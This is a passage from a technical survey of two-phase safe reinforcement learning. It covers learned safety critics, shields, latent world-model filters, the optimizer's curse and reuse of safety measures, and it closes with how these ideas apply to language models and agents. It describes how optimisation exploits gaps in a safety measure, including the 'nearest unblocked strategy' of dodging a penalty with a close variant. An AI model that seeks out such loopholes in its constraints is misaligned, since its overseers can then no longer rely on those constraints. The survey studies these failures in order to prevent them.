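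The designer can also make unlucky events more frequent, but then has to correct for it. Suppose the courier's wheel slips once in 1,000 crossings and 40 per cent of slips end in a fall, so the true risk is 0.0004. A thousand ordinary simulations will probably contain no fall at all. If the simulator makes the wheel slip half the time, a thousand runs contain about 200 falls. Each one then counts as $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$ of a fall, which gives the right answer:

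$$\frac{200 \times 0.002}{1000} = 0.0004.$$

This estimate has a typical error of about 6 per cent. Ordinary simulation would need 625,000 runs to match it.

Oversampling reduces only the error due to chance. If the real wheel slips once in 250 crossings, the real risk is 0.0016, but the simulation will still return 0.0004 however many times it runs. With a threshold of 0.001, the designer would certify a bridge that is too dangerous. Small errors can also build up. In Goodall and Belardinelli's analysis, a model whose transition probabilities are off by 0.005 at each step can give a 20-step risk that is off by up to 0.1. More simulation can't reveal such errors, so the designer needs some real trials, or thousands if the accidents are rare.

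### Safety critics outside their training data

Simulated training data can also contain too few failures. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will fall within a fixed number of steps. As the robot improves, it falls less often, so a critic trained on recent data would have almost no failures to learn from. They therefore store failures separately and draw a fixed share of every training batch from them.

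This keeps rare failures in the training data but oversamples them without the correction. If half of each batch were failures and the true rate were one in 1,000, the network's output would greatly overstate the probability of a fall. Ju and colleagues use the output mainly as a score to steer the filter, which is less demanding than certifying a risk.

They trained the robot on flat ground and tested it on uneven ground, with random pushes and errors in its movements. The robot stayed upright more often with their method than with an unfiltered policy or a filter that predicted only one step ahead. Predicting 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked better than predicting 50. The longer prediction was harder to train with a learned critic and often too cautious on unfamiliar ground, although predicting further ahead would not make the risk estimate worse if the model were exact.

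The critic is a group of networks, and the filter relies on the more pessimistic ones. But the more the networks disagree, the less the filter corrects the robot's actions. In the simplest case the correction is proportional to $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the amount of disagreement, so it is half as large when $\sigma$ is 1 as when the networks agree. Ju and colleagues do this so that the filter can relax a condition it may be unable to meet. This seems risky, because disagreement tends to be greatest in situations unlike the training data, where the robot may need the filter most.

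Other critics learn inside a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how the list will change. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that the training data usually come from a policy whose only objective is safety. In a task that involves moving a bag, such a policy might never touch the bag, so the data contain few of the actions that the task policy will propose. The critic has to extrapolate to those actions, and the reward-seeking phase can favour the ones whose safety estimates are wrong.

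RECREG also has a world-model version, which simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy and counts how many of the predicted runs break the rule. In Seaquest, it earned more reward than the methods it was compared with and had a low rate of violations. But its safety guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate enough, which nobody has verified for a network of this size. *FAITH* (2026) describes its own critic as "a learned practical safety estimate instead of a formal certificate". The critic's estimate is not a certificate because it contains approximation error and discounts future danger.

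### When the state is itself a guess

All these methods estimate the danger of an action in a given state, but the agent often can't observe the state fully. The courier may not be able to tell black ice from wet tarmac, but can calculate the risk by averaging over the possible states. If there is a 10 per cent chance of ice, and ice causes a fall 40 per cent of the time, the risk of riding is 4 per cent.

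Averaging goes wrong if it comes after choosing the best action for each state. Suppose there is thick fog and the canal is equally likely to be just to the left or just to the right. If it is on the left, the courier can turn right safely, and if it is on the right, they can turn left. Each state has an achievable risk of 0, so the average is also 0. But a courier who has to turn now, without knowing where the canal is, has a 50 per cent chance of riding into it. In general,

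$$\sum_s b(s)\,\min_a \rho(s,a) \;\le\; \min_a \sum_s b(s)\,\rho(s,a),$$

where $b(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ and $\rho(s,a)$ is the risk of taking action $a$ there and behaving as safely as possible afterwards. A safety measure computed for visible states and then averaged gives the left-hand side, which can be far too low. Even the right-hand side is optimistic, because $\rho$ assumes that the fog lifts after the first action.

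An agent can reduce the problem by using its past observations. RECREG's world model has a memory, so in Seaquest it can learn to track how long ago the submarine picked up a diver. Fatemi and colleagues use a network to build each patient's state from all the observations so far and the last treatment. The observations are 44 measurements averaged over four hours, with missing values filled in from similar records. But if two patients have the same recorded history and one has an undetected internal bleed, the network gives both the same state and therefore the same estimated danger.

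Goodall and Belardinelli note that a shield can still guarantee safety under partial observation if the designer knows which transitions are possible. The shield can then keep a list of every state the agent might be in and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. In the fog, stopping would pass this test, but turning either way would not. A learned safety measure can't supply such a list, because a transition that is missing from the data may still be possible.

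## How reward-seeking exploits errors and omissions in the safety measure

A safety measure can be right about nearly every plan and still be wrong about the one the agent chooses. Suppose the courier has 1,000 possible plans for the day, of which 100 are unsafe. The unsafe plans earn the most because the quickest routes cross the most ice. The safety measure certifies 95 per cent of the safe plans and only 2 per cent of the unsafe ones.

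On average, the certified set then contains 855 safe plans and 2 unsafe ones. A courier who picked a certified plan at random would get an unsafe one about 0.2 per cent of the time. But the reward-seeking phase picks the best-paid certified plan, which is unsafe whenever the measure has wrongly certified at least one of the 100 unsafe plans. The probability of this is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

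The result depends on three assumptions:

- **Unsafe plans earn the most.** If pay had nothing to do with safety, the best-paid certified plan would be unsafe only about 0.2 per cent of the time, like a random one.
- **The errors are independent.** If the measure always certified either all 100 unsafe plans or none of them, the probability would be 2 per cent.
- **The search covers every plan.** A courier who compared only ten plans drawn at random would end up with an unsafe one about 2 per cent of the time. With 100 plans, the figure would be about 18 per cent.

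Real problems usually lie in between, but reward and danger often go together, as with a drone that has to fly close to the ceiling. To reduce the 87 per cent to 1 per cent, the measure would have to certify no more than one in 10,000 unsafe plans.

A safety measure can be wrong for different reasons, which call for different remedies. *Estimation error* comes from limited or noisy data about familiar situations, so more data of the same kind reduces it. *Unfamiliar states* are absent from the training data, so more of the same data doesn't help. *Omitted harms* are missing from the definition of failure, so even an exact measure will certify actions that cause them.

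### Estimation error and the optimizer's curse

The option with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than its estimate, even if no estimate is biased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a random error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 100 such options, it would average about 2.5.

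The effect is weaker when the true values are far apart, because luck then has less influence on which option is chosen. A 2007 correction by Smith and Winkler replaced some wrong figures but did not change this finding.

The curse also affects the safety-evaluation phase, before any reward is involved. A program computes the smallest achievable probability of failure by taking the lowest estimated risk over all actions in each state. If three actions each have a true risk of 4 per cent and the estimates have a standard error of 1 percentage point, the lowest estimate averages 3.15 per cent. The program then uses this figure to update the risk estimates for earlier states, so the error spreads to them.

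*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested two one-phase methods, constrained policy optimisation and a version of the method that puts an adjustable penalty on harm. It compared their estimates of harm with the average over 1,000 runs of the same policy, and the estimates were consistently too low. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found severe underestimation in a version of soft actor-critic with a penalty on harm. Both papers attribute the underestimation to training, which moves the policy towards actions with low estimated harm, and therefore towards actions whose harm is underestimated.

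Errors in estimating harm also matter more than errors in estimating reward. If every estimate of a route's pay is 5 points too high, the courier still picks the best-paid route. But if every estimate of risk is 1 percentage point too low, a route with a 5.5 per cent risk passes a 5 per cent threshold. Wu and colleagues make this point, as does *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which covers learning from recorded data.

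Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards the value that seemed likely beforehand. Suppose routes typically have a risk of 4 per cent, give or take 1 percentage point, and the estimates have errors of the same size. An estimate of 2 per cent then becomes 3 per cent. The correction works if the designer knows the typical risk, which is difficult to determine for rare accidents.

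### Ensembles and safety margins

Wu and colleagues train several networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and use

$$\text{harm estimate} = \text{mean} + k \times \text{standard deviation}.$$

With $k = 2$, the estimate was approximately an upper bound on the true harm in two test tasks. But a higher estimate also rules out some safe policies, which can reduce the reward. Wu and colleagues therefore change the training objective so that the policy moves around less once it is near a good solution. More data then comes from that area, so the networks agree more closely and the margin shrinks. This let them set $k$ to 0.5.

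An ensemble can miss an error that all its networks share, and networks that learn from the same data may well share errors. Gao and colleagues tested a simpler version that takes the higher of two harm estimates. This reduced the underestimation of harm but did not eliminate it, because the two networks' errors remained correlated.

Adding a fixed amount to the estimated harm reduced the reward, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. A constant raises the estimate equally for safe and dangerous states, so it does little to steer the agent away from the dangerous ones.

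One method stores states where harm has occurred and raises its estimate of harm for similar states. It adjusts the size of the increase by comparing earlier estimates with the harm in recent runs. On eight simulated tasks, it reduced violations while earning about as much reward as standard methods, and its estimates came close to the measured harm. However, its memory contains only dangers the agent has already encountered.

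Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, still list biased harm estimates as a cause of violations in methods that learn from data from earlier policies. They use critics that predict a distribution of future harm instead of a single average, and also limit the harm the agent may cause while exploring.

### States outside the training data

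Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it as a target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided such failures into four varieties:

- *Regressional*: choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors, as in the optimizer's curse.
- *Extremal*: the search reaches unusual situations where the score no longer tracks the goal.
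- *Causal*: the score and the goal have a common cause, so changing one doesn't change the other. If cautious couriers prefer heavy bicycles, heavy bicycles will have few accidents, but giving one to a reckless courier may not help.
- *Adversarial*: someone else has a reason to manipulate the score.

The extremal variety is a particular problem for learned safety measures. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, illustrate it with a simulated car whose world model had no data on one of two forbidden zones. The model predicted that an action that would take the car into that zone would instead make it jump to a safe place, so a filter that relies on this prediction certifies the action.

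Their remedy is to count unfamiliar transitions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next state, and treat a transition as unfamiliar if the networks disagree too much. The fallback policy then learns to avoid both known dangers and places where the predictions are unreliable. The filter that Ju and colleagues designed for the four-legged robot does the opposite, correcting actions less when its networks disagree.

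Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. They ran each method from 1,000 starting positions:

| Method | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Filter that ignores unfamiliarity | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Conservative critic (CQL) | 63% | 33% | 4% |
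| Conservative critic with a learned model (COMBO) | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Filter that avoids unfamiliar transitions | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Same, but also avoiding random transitions | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The uncertainty-aware filter halved the failure rate, but one run in five still failed. It also replaced 38 per cent of actions, against 7 per cent for the plain filter. The version in the last row did not distinguish lack of knowledge from randomness, so it also avoided transitions that were merely unpredictable and left many more runs unfinished.

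The filter's ability to detect unsafe states depends heavily on the threshold for disagreement. In a test with the simulated car, where the training data contained no failures, the calibrated filter detected 95 per cent of unsafe states. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, it detected only 43 per cent. Their calibration method guarantees few false alarms on familiar transitions, but not that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones. They also warn that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations.

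High accuracy on recorded data is weak evidence of safety. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a network to predict collisions from 1,500 recorded runs per group of tasks, then trains a robot policy inside a learned video model, penalising predicted collisions. On data kept out of training, the network rated a step with a collision as riskier than a step without one 91 to 97 per cent of the time. The trained policy completed 64.5 per cent of the main simulated tasks, but only 53.25 per cent without a collision, so about one in six of its successes involved a collision.

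This doesn't prove that the policy exploited errors in the network. The policy it started from had collisions in about a quarter of its successes, so training reduced collisions. But a designer could not have told from the accuracy figures how often the final policy would collide. The predicted harm was half the permitted limit, but *SafeDojo* notes that this does not show the policy meets the original limit in deployment.

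### Pessimistic critics and retraining

Another approach is to overstate danger deliberately in the places where the policy is heading. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic $Q$ to estimate the probability of failure and add this term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big).$$

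It raises the estimated danger of actions that the current policy $\pi$ is likely to choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. It therefore adds the most caution when the policy starts to choose actions that the agent has rarely tried. As the agent tries these actions and they enter the data, the average estimated danger of the policy's actions moves closer to the average for actions in the data.

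In each round, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated danger. It then retrains the critic and the policy on what happened, limiting how far the policy may change. Choosing the lowest of up to 100 noisy estimates reintroduces the optimizer's curse, so the critic's pessimism must also offset that.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy's probability of failure is at most

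$$p + n + \frac{\gamma\, g \sqrt{2u}}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{m}{1-\gamma},$$

where $p$ is the permitted probability, $n$ is the sampling error, $m$ is the critic's average overstatement and $u$ limits the change in policy. The number $g$ is the largest amount by which the new policy's choice in a single state changes the expected danger. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and both $u$ and $g$ are 0.01, the third term is 14, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The critic would have to overstate danger by 0.14 on average to cancel it.

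The experiments are more persuasive. In five simulated robot environments, the method had up to 50 per cent fewer failures than earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. An ensemble of critics also eventually reached almost zero failures, but took longer. Even when the permitted failure probability was zero, the agent failed quite often at first because the critic had not yet learned what was dangerous.

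Seo and colleagues' results are less favourable to pessimism, since both conservative critics had more failures than the plain filter. This may be because those critics learned from a fixed set of recordings, so their errors could not be corrected with new data. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) also learns from recordings, but it raises the estimated harm and lowers the estimated reward specifically for unsafe and unfamiliar actions.

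Suppose that, in the example of the 1,000 plans, a more pessimistic measure certifies only 0.1 per cent of unsafe plans, but also only 60 per cent of safe ones. The certified plan with the highest reward is then unsafe 9.5 per cent of the time instead of 87 per cent, but the measure now has a 40 per cent chance of rejecting the best safe plan.

With retraining, the courier follows the best-paid certified plan and crosses it off after an accident. The original measure certified two unsafe plans on average, so the courier would have about two accidents before only safe plans remained. If an unsafe plan causes an accident on one day in 25, finding both would take about 50 days. A simulator could find them without hurting anyone, but only if it represents the ice correctly.

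### Harms missing from the definition of failure

Suppose the designer defines failure as the courier falling. The pavement is gritted, so riding there is quick and the courier rarely falls, but pedestrians have to jump out of the way. Even an exact safety measure certifies this plan, and the reward-seeking phase chooses it because it is fast.

The designer could add collisions with pedestrians to the definition. The courier might then ride down the pavement ringing a bell, hitting no one but making people step into the road. If the designer bans the pavement, the courier may use the gritted path through the playground. The courier switches to each new plan because it saves nearly as much time as the previous one and the current definition permits it.

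Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this pattern, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named. Suppose an AI's best option is $X$, and its designers add a penalty $P$ that they hope covers everything like $X$. The new best option may be $X'$, a close variant of $X$ that avoids the penalty. In Arbital's example, the designers of an AI meant to produce human happiness respond to each bad strategy with another fix.

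Removing actions from the agent's options has the same weakness as penalising them. Whatever made a blocked plan attractive still earns reward, so the agent is likely to choose a similar plan instead. Projecting a blocked action onto the nearest certified one selects a similar action by design. This is harmless if the boundary of the certified set is in the right place, but if the boundary is slightly wrong, the projected action may be unsafe.

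Omissions can be hard to avoid because they depend on what the data records. *SafeDojo* labels each step only as a collision or not, and acknowledges that this leaves out the force of a contact and how close the robot came to an obstacle. Training a policy with these labels therefore doesn't favor a light touch over a heavy blow, or a wide gap over a narrow one.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that can avoid some harms nobody has listed. The agent considers a range of models that fit its past experience and judges each action by the model that predicts the least reward. If an event has never happened, one of these models can predict that it would reduce all future reward to zero, because no past observation contradicts that prediction. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore prefers other actions to one that might cause the event, or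 asks a human mentor what to do.

The paper proves that such an agent probably won't cause an unprecedented event on its own. The probability that it asks the mentor falls towards zero over time, but the paper gives no bound on how long this takes. The rule also discourages harmless novelties, and it doesn't cover harms that have already happened without anyone recording them as failures, such as pedestrians having to jump out of the way of bicycles.

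### Does it help to compute the measure without reward?

A defender of the two-phase approach can reply that reward cannot distort a measure computed without it. Rahman and colleagues, for example, train an adversary to cause as much harm as possible and use its critic as the safety measure. The critic estimates the harm that would follow if the agent took an action and the adversary then took over. This estimate does not use the task reward, and it is cautious because the real agent will usually behave better than the adversary.

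The reply is partly right. In a one-phase method, training actively lowers the estimated harm, so it favours actions whose danger the critic underestimates. In the second phase of a two-phase method, an action only has to pass the threshold, and lowering its estimate further earns no reward. A fixed measure also has fixed errors, which designers can look for before they use it. An exact measure has no errors to exploit, which is why Goodall and Belardinelli's safety guarantee covers every task policy.

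But the measure in the example of the 1,000 plans was also fixed and computed without reward. Seeking reward determined which of its existing errors mattered. Rahman and colleagues assume that their adversary has explored enough to find the worst behaviour everywhere. If the adversary missed a dangerous street, the critic may rate that street as safe, and a task policy will use it if doing so earns high reward. The learned filter of Oh and colleagues allowed some violations, and in the block-pulling task 30 per cent of runs failed under a filter whose safety value did not depend on the task reward.

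A designer who knows the reward can use it to decide where to look for errors in the safety measure. An inspector who checked 100 certified plans at random would find no unsafe plan about 79 per cent of the time. However, the ten certified plans with the highest rewards would almost certainly include all the unsafe ones. If the reward changed, other plans would have the highest rewards and the inspector would have to check again.

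## Reusing one safety measure for new rewards and environments

If a safety measure doesn't depend on the reward, a designer can keep it and repeat only the reward-seeking phase for each new task. Maeda and colleagues list among the main advantages of their method that the threat function from one problem can be reused in another with a different reward and the same safety constraint.

Reuse could save a lot of training, because all the tasks share one safety-evaluation phase. For example, a filter that took a million training steps would average 50,000 steps per task if 20 tasks used it.

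### Conditions for reuse

According to Oh and colleagues, one filter can serve any number of task policies as long as the transition probabilities and the definition of failure stay the same. A new task can easily change the transition probabilities. Suppose the courier switches to heavier parcels because they pay more, and the loaded bicycle slows by only 0.5 metres per second each second instead of 1. Stopping from 3 metres per second now takes $2.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5$ metres instead of 3. If the courier is riding at that speed five metres from the canal, the old safety value is still 2, but the courier can no longer stop in time.

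The second condition fails if, for example, customers start refusing crushed parcels. A measure that counts only falls has no information about that harm.

When some risk is allowed, the threshold also depends on the length of the run. Corollary 2 divides the limit by the number of steps, so without discounting, a task twice as long needs a threshold half as high. The threat function must also cover the extra steps. A learned measure has to be accurate wherever the new reward leads the agent, including places it had no reason to visit in the old task.

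### Three simulated tasks

Maeda and colleagues tested their method on three tasks in two dimensions:

- In *Circuit*, a vehicle has 200 steps to drive round a track without hitting the wall. One lap is worth 1,250 points and a collision costs 200. At each step, the agent chooses among 15 combinations of steering and acceleration.
- In *Jam*, the agent has 100 steps to leave a square room containing eight randomly moving obstacles. Getting to the exit is worth about 85 points and a collision costs 50. Obstacles disappear when they enter any of the other three corners, because otherwise the agent would sometimes have no way to avoid a collision.
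- In *Point Gather*, the agent collects two apples while avoiding ten bombs. Its state has 29 dimensions.

The reward-seeking phase used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns action values. The first competing method was also a DQN, but with a penalty on harm, which allows a fairly direct comparison between removing dangerous actions and penalising them. The second was constrained policy optimisation (CPO). The third was model predictive control (MPC), which searches a few steps ahead at every decision and takes the most rewarding action it finds safe.

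Over ten training runs, the two-phase method had the highest reward and the lowest crash rate during almost all of training in Circuit and Jam. In Point Gather, the penalised DQN earned more reward, but its crash rate was about 80 per cent.

### Narrower circuits and more obstacles

Maeda and colleagues then tested the trained agents, except CPO, in changed environments. The tables give the average reward, with the crash rate in brackets. The DQN weights multiply an extra penalty for harm.

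| Circuit | Two-phase method | MPC, 4 steps | DQN, weight 0 | DQN, weight 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,439 (0%) | 1,055 (35%) | 1,432 (5%) | 933 (40%) |
| Narrowed | 377 (0%) | 959 (55%) | −151 (100%) | −145 (99%) |
| Circular, original width | 130 (0%) | 351 (0%) | −189 (100%) | −171 (100%) |
| Computing time per run | 1.0 s | 36.5 s | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |

| Jam | Two-phase method | MPC, 2 steps | MPC, 3 steps | DQN, weight 5 | DQN, weight 500 |
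|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 obstacles | 78.2 (0%) | 47.5 (33%) | 77.5 (5%) | 77.2 (4%) | 4.4 (17%) |
| 8 obstacles (original) | 69.1 (0%) | 21.3 (59%) | 65.3 (20%) | 47.1 (38%) | −1.0 (24%) |
| 15 obstacles | 33.0 (2%) | −2.5 (80%) | 36.6 (45%) | 16.5 (66%) | −16.8 (51%) |
| Computing time per run | 1.2 s | 2.8 s | 285 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |

The two-phase method stayed safe on the changed circuit because its threat function treats each obstacle separately and adds up the results. A new wall is a new set of fixed points, and the danger of approaching any one of them is the same as before because the transition probabilities in each one-obstacle world have not changed. Maeda and colleagues attribute the DQN's crashes to its not knowing where the new wall was, so the comparison partly reflects which method had that information.

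The reward transferred much less well than safety did. On the narrowed circuit, the two-phase agent earned less than a third of the value of a lap. On the circular one, MPC earned nearly three times as much as the agent, also without crashing. The filter kept the agent off the walls, but its task policy was trained on a different track. Repeating the reward-seeking phase on the new track would probably help, though the paper reports no such test.

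The choice between 377 points with no crashes and 959 points with a 55 per cent crash rate depends on how bad a crash is. The scores already include a 200-point crash penalty. If each failed run contains one crash, the two methods would score the same with a penalty of about 1,260 points, roughly the value of a lap.

MPC was slow because it had to repeat its search at every step. With 15 actions, there are $15^4 = 50{,}625$ possible four-action sequences. In Jam, looking three steps ahead took almost 3 seconds per decision, compared with 12 milliseconds for the two-phase method. Looking further ahead took too long to test. Maeda and colleagues point out that a short lookahead can also lead the agent into a state where a catastrophe is imminent.

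All these tests changed the surroundings but kept the same task. They are good evidence that a threat function built from single obstacles can handle new layouts, but they don't test whether it can be reused with a new reward.

### The gap between the theorem and the experiments

Corollary 2 does not explain the low crash rates, because the experiments did not establish its conditions. The corollary requires a baseline policy whose threat at the start is within the threshold. For a 200-step run with a 5 per cent limit and no discounting, that threshold is 0.025 per cent. Maeda and colleagues used a heuristic baseline that steers partly at random, and they describe it as not necessarily safe. Such a baseline would almost certainly hit the wall within 200 steps.

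The threat network also learned from simulations only five steps long, while the corollary concerns danger over the whole run. This may have mattered little in Circuit, where the vehicle's top speed is 0.1 units per step and it can brake by 0.02 per step. It can always stop within five steps, so any crash into a wall that it can no longer avoid must happen within that time. This reasoning doesn't work in Jam, where the obstacles keep moving after the agent has stopped.

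The crash rates are therefore measurements, so the true rate may be above zero even where no crashes were seen. Entries such as 99 per cent suggest at least 100 test runs each. If there were 100, seeing no crashes would be compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3 per cent.

### Safety filters that work from camera images

Some failures are hard to describe with positions and speeds. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that stops a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. It works in three steps:

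1. A world model learns from recorded runs. Its compressed form of the camera images is the *latent state*.
2. People label the images that show a spill, and a classifier learns to recognise spills from the latent state. Its output serves as the safety margin.
3. Reinforcement learning inside the world model estimates the safety value from reachability analysis and produces a fallback policy.

The recordings consisted of 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 runs in which a person lifted the bag safely, and 150 runs with spills. Nakamura and colleagues then applied the same filter to actions from three sources. When a person operated the arm remotely, the filter blocked sharp upward pulls on the closed end of the bag but allowed lifting from the open end. A weak policy, which had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it,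 and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. A strong policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

This is direct evidence that one filter can serve several task policies, although all of them were handling the same kind of bag.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter in new conditions by replaying a recorded movement known to cause a spill. The filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from a red one on a black tablecloth. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer, although with the classic ones it started to intervene too late. They suggest that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but the world model had no data on how they would move. This fits the conditions for reuse, since the filter still worked when the appearance changed but not when the dynamics did.

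Gaps in the data can also make a filter too cautious. In a simulated driving task, Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model only on driving straight and turning left. The filter then rated states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape.

A filter can depend on the original task through its data, even if its definition of safety does not include reward. In Seo and colleagues' block-pulling experiment, all 3,000 training runs came from the task policy that the filter would later supervise. A new reward could lead the robot into situations that those runs never covered. Their remedy of avoiding unfamiliar transitions helps, but they still assume that the robot starts in a familiar safe state and encounters no unknown disturbances or visual distractions.

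*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that reacts to such changes during operation. It compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next image, and considers a wider range of states when recent errors are larger. It then uses the lowest safety value in that range. This should make the filter more cautious with a bag that moves unexpectedly, but it may not adapt in time to prevent the first spill.

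Adjustments of this kind cannot restore information the encoder has discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a filter can distinguish only what the encoder keeps. If an open bag and a sealed one have the same latent state, the filter must either block a fast lift for both or allow it for both.

### Changing the definition of failure

Nakamura and colleagues had to compute a new safety value for every additional constraint. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, remove this step by giving the filter an image of what to avoid. During training, they draw random images from the world model's data and treat each as a possible failure. The filter learns how close the robot would come to the situation in the image if it acted to stay as far away as possible. A user can then supply a different image without retraining the filter.

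In a simulated driving task, the fallback policy kept the car safe in 92.4 per cent of runs from 250 starting states where safety was possible, compared with 90.8 per cent for a filter trained on one fixed obstacle. On a real robot arm sweeping sweets across a table, Agrawal and colleagues compared their adjustable filter with three fixed filters, each trained for a different forbidden region. When they chose a new region between two of those regions, only the adjustable filter detected the danger.

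This flexibility has limits. The filter needs a measure of similarity between images, and the raw similarity from the world model worked poorly, so Agrawal and colleagues trained a separate network on labelled positions of the car or the sweets. The user can move the forbidden region, but a different kind of failure, such as a broken cup, would probably need new labels. The method also works only on images like those used to train the world model.

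A user can set how cautious the filter is. With the setting used for the robot arm, the similarity test should recognise at least 90 per cent of the situations that the user would call failures. That guarantee does not cover the learned safety value, which may also contain errors.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) studies whether one filter can follow constraints stated in words, including constraints it was not trained on.

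### Reusing policies and predictions

An agent can also reuse a safe policy. *CEM* (Yang and Spaan, 2023) trains an agent without a task reward to spread its time as evenly as possible over the states it can reach, while keeping expected harm below a limit. This exploration policy then guides a second agent as it learns a task. How closely the second agent imitates the guide depends on how safe its own behaviour is, and the guide takes over when the second agent starts to act unsafely.

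Yang and Spaan compared three guides on two simulated robot tasks, reaching a goal and pressing a button:

- A guide that explored widely without regard to safety led to high rewards quickly, but the agent was not clearly safer than one learning from scratch. Yang and Spaan did not let this guide take over.
- A very cautious guide kept the agent safe, but the agent earned less than one learning from scratch.
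- A guide that balanced exploration and safety led to high rewards quickly while keeping training safe.

A further option is to store predictions that make it easy to recalculate both reward and harm. Suppose that on one of their usual rounds the courier averages 10 deliveries, 0.01 falls and 3 near misses with pedestrians. If a new rule counts each near miss as 0.02 of a fall, the expected harm of that round becomes $0.01 + 3 \times 0.02 = 0.07$, and the courier can work this out without riding it again. *Successor features* are predictions of this kind. If $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$ lists the expected discounted totals under policy $\pi$, then

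$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w_r \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q_c^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w_c,$$

where $w_r$ and $w_c$ are the weights that the new task gives to each item for reward and for safety. Unlike a fixed threat function, this allows the definition of harm to change, provided that the list already includes the relevant events. The transition probabilities still have to stay the same.

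*Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses these predictions to combine old policies for a new task. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value of $Q_r + \lambda Q_c$ under any of the old policies. This is the one-phase approach, with a multiplier $\lambda$ on safety, so the agent does not certify an action as safe before taking it. The paper's theorem limits how far the combined score can fall below the best possible, depending on how much the tasks differ and how accurate $\lambda$ is, but it does not separately limit harm.

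In a grid world, a simulated robot arm and a navigation task, this method generally had the fewest failures of the transfer methods tested, though exploration still caused some. One of the other methods, based on *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features* (2021), avoids policies whose total reward varies a lot. It also avoided objects that occasionally gave a bonus, because a chance of extra reward increases that variation.

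Feng and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for each new task from the old policies, without training on the new task first. Fixing $\lambda$ at 0 or 1, or updating the estimate less often, led to more failures.

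## Two-phase safety in language models and AI agents

A language model writes a reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers have applied safety measures and fallback policies to this process, and to agents that use a language model to shop online, run programs or steer a vehicle. The mathematics needs few changes, but failure is much harder to define, because the harm often depends on what a reader does with the text or how a website responds to a click.

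### Text generation as a decision problem

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats text generation as a constrained MDP. The state is the user's prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transition adds that token to the text, so it is deterministic and known exactly. One function scores the finished reply for helpfulness, and another scores partial replies for harm. The total harm must stay within a budget.

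Suppose a customer asks the courier firm's chat assistant where another customer lives. No single token of the address is harmful, but once the assistant has written "She lives at 14", most natural continuations are harmful. A safety measure therefore has to account for how the text is likely to continue, as it had to account for where the courier riding towards the canal was likely to end up.

Language models have too many possible states to store a value for each one. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which gives about $10^{255}$ possible replies of 50 tokens. Designers therefore use neural networks to estimate the danger of each state.

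For an agent, the action that matters is a whole command, such as a click or a *tool call* (a request to run another program). *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a command from the tokens that make it up. Only the finished command affects anything outside the model. The transition then includes whatever the website, program or user does next, and the designer rarely knows the probabilities of those responses.

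### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

The usual way to make a language model safer is to train it on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

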